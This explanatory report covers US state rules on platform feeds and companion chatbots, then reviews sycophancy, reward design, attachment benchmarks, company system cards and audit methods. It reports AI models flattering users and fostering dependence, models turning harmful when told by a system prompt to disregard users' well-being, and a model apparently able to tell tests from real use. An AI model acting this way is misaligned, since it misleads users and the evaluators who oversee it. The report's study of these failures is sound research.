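### Can American states impose these rules?

Meta agreed to its restrictions, so no court had to decide whether the states could have imposed them. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026), legal scholar Jeff Kosseff argues that some of them restrict speech in ways the states can't directly impose. Ruane doubts that users who object will have any way to challenge the restrictions.

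Legal requirements for platforms are uncertain, as California's law on addictive feeds shows. SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data and past behaviour without a parent's consent. It also restricts notifications at night and during school. The state's attorney general enforces the law. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block it.

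In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of SB 976 stand for the time being. The judges thought that whether a personalized feed expresses a platform's own views may depend on how its algorithm works, and a trade group couldn't establish that for all its members. Meta then sued in its own name that November. It must show that its feed expresses its own views, which is harder the more its algorithm simply follows what keeps each user watching. No final ruling in that case is known. Jackson describes the results of challenges to comparable state laws as mixed, with many still pending in September 2026.

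The same Ninth Circuit decision blocked the part of SB 976 that required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The judges considered the requirement a content-based restriction. Eleven months later, Biedscheid took nearly the opposite view and ordered Meta to hide the counts because they had so little to do with content. Meta agreed to do the same in its settlement, so it will hide like counts from teenagers in California under a consent judgment even though the statutory requirement is blocked.

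Chatbot laws will probably raise harder questions. Courts generally allow governments to require short, factual disclosures in commerce, so a requirement to tell users that a companion chatbot isn't human has a good chance of surviving a court challenge. Washington's ban on excessive praise is more likely to be struck down because it restricts what the chatbot says. A state could avoid restricting speech directly by regulating training, for instance by forbidding companies to reward a model for prolonging conversations with minors. The companies would probably answer that choosing what to reward is how they decide what their chatbot says.

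## What could developers measure and train for instead?

A plaintiff who calls a chatbot's design defective usually has to describe a safer one. Florida's complaint against OpenAI doesn't, but there are several specific alternatives. A developer could stop rewarding models for winning users' approval, judge models by how users are doing months later, refuse to launch a model that flatters too much, or change how the chatbot handles long sessions and goodbyes. Most of these changes would be inexpensive. It is much less certain that they would leave users better off, because hardly anyone has tested them.

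### Taking approval out of the reward

The most direct change is to give thumbs-up ratings and return visits no weight in training. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the version that gave hearts no weight got the best helpfulness score of the three. This alternative design is unusually convenient for a plaintiff because the two products differ by one number in the training settings.

Setting that number to zero doesn't guarantee an honest chatbot. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic even though nobody had rewarded it for giving in to users. Setting the number to zero also discards information, since people press thumbs-down on wrong answers as well as unwelcome ones. A developer could still use those ratings to find errors for staff to check, without training the model to earn better ratings.

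Retention can also influence which model a company releases, even if the company caps flattery. Suppose it rejects any model that endorses mistaken beliefs in more than 5% of test conversations, then releases the remaining candidate with the highest retention. Three candidates score 1%, 3% and 4.9%. If flattery brings people back, the company will release the one at 4.9%, and will probably end up near the limit at the next launch too. It would do better to choose on accuracy and safety, and monitor retention for sudden falls, which may mean that something is broken.

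### Asking people later

After withdrawing its GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". An obvious remedy is to ask users a week or a month later whether the conversation helped.

Delaying the rating helps only if people find out in the meantime that the advice was bad. Suppose 70% of users approve of a flattering reply at the time and 60% approve of a candid one. If the candid reply's rating stays the same, it overtakes the flattering one only when more than one in seven of the people who liked the flattery change their minds. Someone who got bad advice about a lease may well do so within a month, but someone whom a chatbot has convinced that a quarrel was entirely their sister's fault may never do so.

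A three-week trial suggests that delay alone would not be enough. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. The neutral version presented several points of view without taking sides, a comparison missing from Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

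People with the flattering chatbot rated their conversations as more helpful than the neutral group did, with no sign of the gap closing. They also felt increasingly understood by it. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, even though they spent no less time with other people.

The company's choice of question therefore matters a great deal. After three weeks, asking users whether the chatbot helped would still have favoured the flattering version, while asking about the rest of their lives would have favoured the neutral one. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had labelled that measure exploratory in advance. Users' answers about their friendships also can't show which of a hundred replies caused the harm, so they are better suited to comparing whole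 versions of a chatbot than to training on individual replies.

### Keeping some users on the old version

After launching a new model, a company could keep a random group of users on the old one for several months and survey both groups. This would catch slow changes that a two-week A/B test misses, such as the fading appeal of the warm chatbots in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

A large company could easily recruit enough people. It would need roughly 4,400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was the gap between emotional and political conversations in that trial.

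Users who leave are harder to account for. If a model makes some users miserable and they quit, a survey of the remaining users will make it look better than it is. The company would have to contact the people who left, and many of them won't answer. An average can also hide serious harm to a few users, so the company would need to count signs of dependence separately.

No public trial appears to have measured both well-being and voluntary return visits. Chai counted return visits but not well-being. Kirk and colleagues measured well-being, but their participants followed a schedule. The trial by MIT and OpenAI came closest because participants could choose how long to talk, but they had to use ChatGPT every day, so it couldn't measure voluntary return visits.

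### Tests that could block a launch

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised testing that could block a launch. Such a test needs a method, a passing score and someone with the authority to stop the launch. Outside researchers have mostly worked on the method.

An early example is *DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), which tested 14 models that are now old. It used 660 prompts, each designed to elicit one of six manipulative behaviours. The models encouraged a sense of friendship in 77% of the relevant conversations, but showed sycophancy in only 13%. A chatbot could therefore pass a sycophancy test while still encouraging users to see it as a friend.

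*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how chatbots respond to users who treat them as companions. It draws on 53 Reddit posts in which people described their bonds with chatbots, and identifies behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Language models wrote 368 messages based on these behaviours, such as one telling the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands the user. Another model then labelled each chatbot reply for traits that encourage attachment, such as claiming feelings, and traits that set boundaries, such as suggesting a friend or a therapist.

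All four models tested encouraged attachment more than they set boundaries. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to point users towards other people when they expressed love or friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when they disclosed grief or depression. OpenAI's o3-mini did better in those cases. The researchers are most worried that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable.

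HumaneBench, from the Silicon Valley group Building Humane Technology, tests how easily someone can switch off a model's good behaviour. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that the benchmark put 800 prompts to 15 models and, in some runs, told them to disregard the user's well-being. ForkLog reports that 67% of the models then began to act harmfully, and that only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. This matters because many companion apps run on another company's model, and the app's owner writes the system prompt.

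ImpactBench is the largest and most recent of these tests. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran it on ten models in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026). It has 809 metrics, each describing one good or bad behaviour. For each metric, a language model plays three teenagers and three adults in six-turn conversations with the chatbot, trying to make the chatbot fail. Another model then judges whether the behaviour occurred. Higher scores are better in every column.

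| Model | Good behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Psychologically harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 66.3% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5% | 59.8% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5% | 64.3% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5% | 49.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8% | 50.5% | 41.5% |
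| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4% | 38.7% | 31.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7% | 39.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 29.8% | 23.6% |

The models help at fairly similar rates but differ widely in how often they avoid harm. That difference is useful to a plaintiff because a rival's much better score suggests that a safer chatbot was feasible. But these are stress tests, so GPT-5.6 Terra's 58.7% score for avoiding harm doesn't mean that it harms two users in five.

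In MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, models avoided soliciting continued engagement in only 1.7% of tests, or one of 60 conversations (six with each of ten models). This result is the most relevant to engagement but also the least reliable. The sample is small, a friendly "anything else on your mind?" might count as soliciting, and several of the definitions are still under review. Compared with adults, teenagers were also 20 percentage points less likely to receive emotional support without language that builds dependence, but that gap apparently comes from 30 conversations with each group.

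People also disagree about what should count as a pass. A panel of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases the panel reviewed. But the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 across metrics, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A company that fails such a test could therefore find a qualified witness to say that it should have passed.

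### Tests see too little of the conversation

Most of these tests are much shorter than the relationships they are meant to predict. INTIMA evaluates the reply to a single message. The raters in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also see only one message and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a conversation they haven't read.

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to equally personal disclosures when the user's earlier disclosures differ. The models responded differently depending on that history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The effect often lasted for several turns after the user had gone back to small talk. A model could therefore pass a test that uses a message on its own, but fail when the same message follows an hour of personal disclosures.

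Developers could also look for dependence in real conversations after launch. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a way to classify emotional overreliance across a user's sessions and checks it against human judgment. The paper avoids defining overreliance by intensity alone, because that would require deciding how much emotional support from a machine is too much. OpenAI already tracks unhealthy attachment before and after deployment, according to its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. A launch rule could require the company to withdraw a model if the rate of unhealthy attachment rises.

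### What the companies report

OpenAI has published the most about emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65–80%. Language models graded the accompanying tests, and a reply passed if it did not break OpenAI's own policies on unhealthy attachment. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reported that GPT-5.2 later scored even higher on the company's internal tests.

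The latest results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with that model in September. OpenAI trained Astra not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among under-18s, which uses some of the hardest examples from real conversations. OpenAI ran and graded this test too. The card also describes alignment tests that can stop even OpenAI's own staff from using a model, so the company knows how to make access to a model depend on a test.

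In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that sycophancy was markedly lower than in Sonnet 4.6 but that, as a side effect, "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, had become slightly more common. Anthropic also found that the model could largely tell tests from real use. It has seen only modest effects of this on behaviour so far, but a model that recognizes a sycophancy test might be more candid in the test than with users.

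Anthropic made some of its fixes outside the model. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. An app that runs the same model with a different prompt may not get the fix.

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic. Character.AI went much further that month and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That removes the risk for teenagers who obey the rule, but there is no known published measurement of what they did afterwards. They may have gone back to their friends or moved to another app.

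### Breaks and goodbyes

ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break when they use it for a long time. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of them take one, and there seems to be no public trial of break prompts in a chatbot. Meta's experience with optional reminders is discouraging, although a prompt that is on by default at least reaches people.

The nearest evidence comes from small studies of other interruptions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested, for about a week, a browser extension that showed risk warnings inside ChatGPT and Claude, but its measures could not establish whether anyone's behaviour changed. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people six chatbots with deliberate obstacles, such as having to draft an answer before seeing the model's. All six made writing tasks slower and more laborious,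 but made people feel the work was more their own. The researchers had dropped a design with long lockouts because it might feel like punishment.

Break prompts may also target the wrong habit. Interviews with young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) suggest that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how that frequency changes over time, signals dependence better than session length does. A prompt based on session length, like the reminders that California and New York require, would miss frequent short visits.

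Training a chatbot to accept a user's goodbye is the easiest remedy to defend. It is feasible, since Flourish, the wellness app in De Freitas and colleagues' study, already does it. Developers can test for it automatically, and users who want to leave lose nothing.

Referring people to friends or professionals is harder to get right. Benchmarks measure whether the chatbot makes the suggestion, not whether anyone follows it. Some people who relied heavily on Claude had no human support left, and advice to call a friend may only remind them of that.

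### Colder models and flattering rivals

A developer that trains a chatbot hard against attachment may produce one that fails people in trouble. One person quoted in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, was embarrassed to use a chatbot but relied on it to get out of bed. The researchers want chatbots to act as a bridge to human help and don't want to limit access.

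The cold chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial did no detectable harm on average. But among participants who chose to say goodbye at the end, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% of those with the other versions. The participants were also from the general public, so the trial provides little evidence about how cold replies affect people in a crisis. Developers should probably train for candour and warmth separately, and test for dismissive replies whenever they test for flattery.

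Competition is the more serious objection. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the one they most wanted to continue with. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that gives up flattery could lose some users like these to a rival that keeps it, similar to how Meta says teenagers switch between apps.

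That risk is real but easy to exaggerate. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two, and all of them chose after short conversations. Despite the protests over GPT-4o, only about one user in a thousand was still choosing it each day when OpenAI retired it. Most people seem to accept the default if it is good at everything else.

### What would an auditor need to see?

As with OpenAI's claim about time spent, an auditor would need a company's internal records of training, releases and bonuses, because tests of the finished chatbot can't show why the company chose it.

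The training records should list the weight on every reward and identify which models wrote the training examples. The auditor should also be able to test the chatbot before and after each stage of training to find which stage introduced any flattery.

The release records matter just as much, and they must cover the candidates the company rejected. Suppose a company chose between two equally accurate and safe candidates at each of ten launches. If retention played no part, the company should have chosen the candidate with higher retention about five times. It would choose that candidate all ten times by chance about once in a thousand. The company might have had an innocent reason for its choices, such as faster replies, but it would have to provide that explanation.

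The auditor would also need the system prompts, the memory settings and a privacy-protected sample of real conversations. Without these, the audit would test the model in a setup that users don't encounter, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

A company could make all this much easier by hiding retention figures from the people who choose the model until after they have chosen. The auditor would then mainly have to check who opened the retention dashboard and when.
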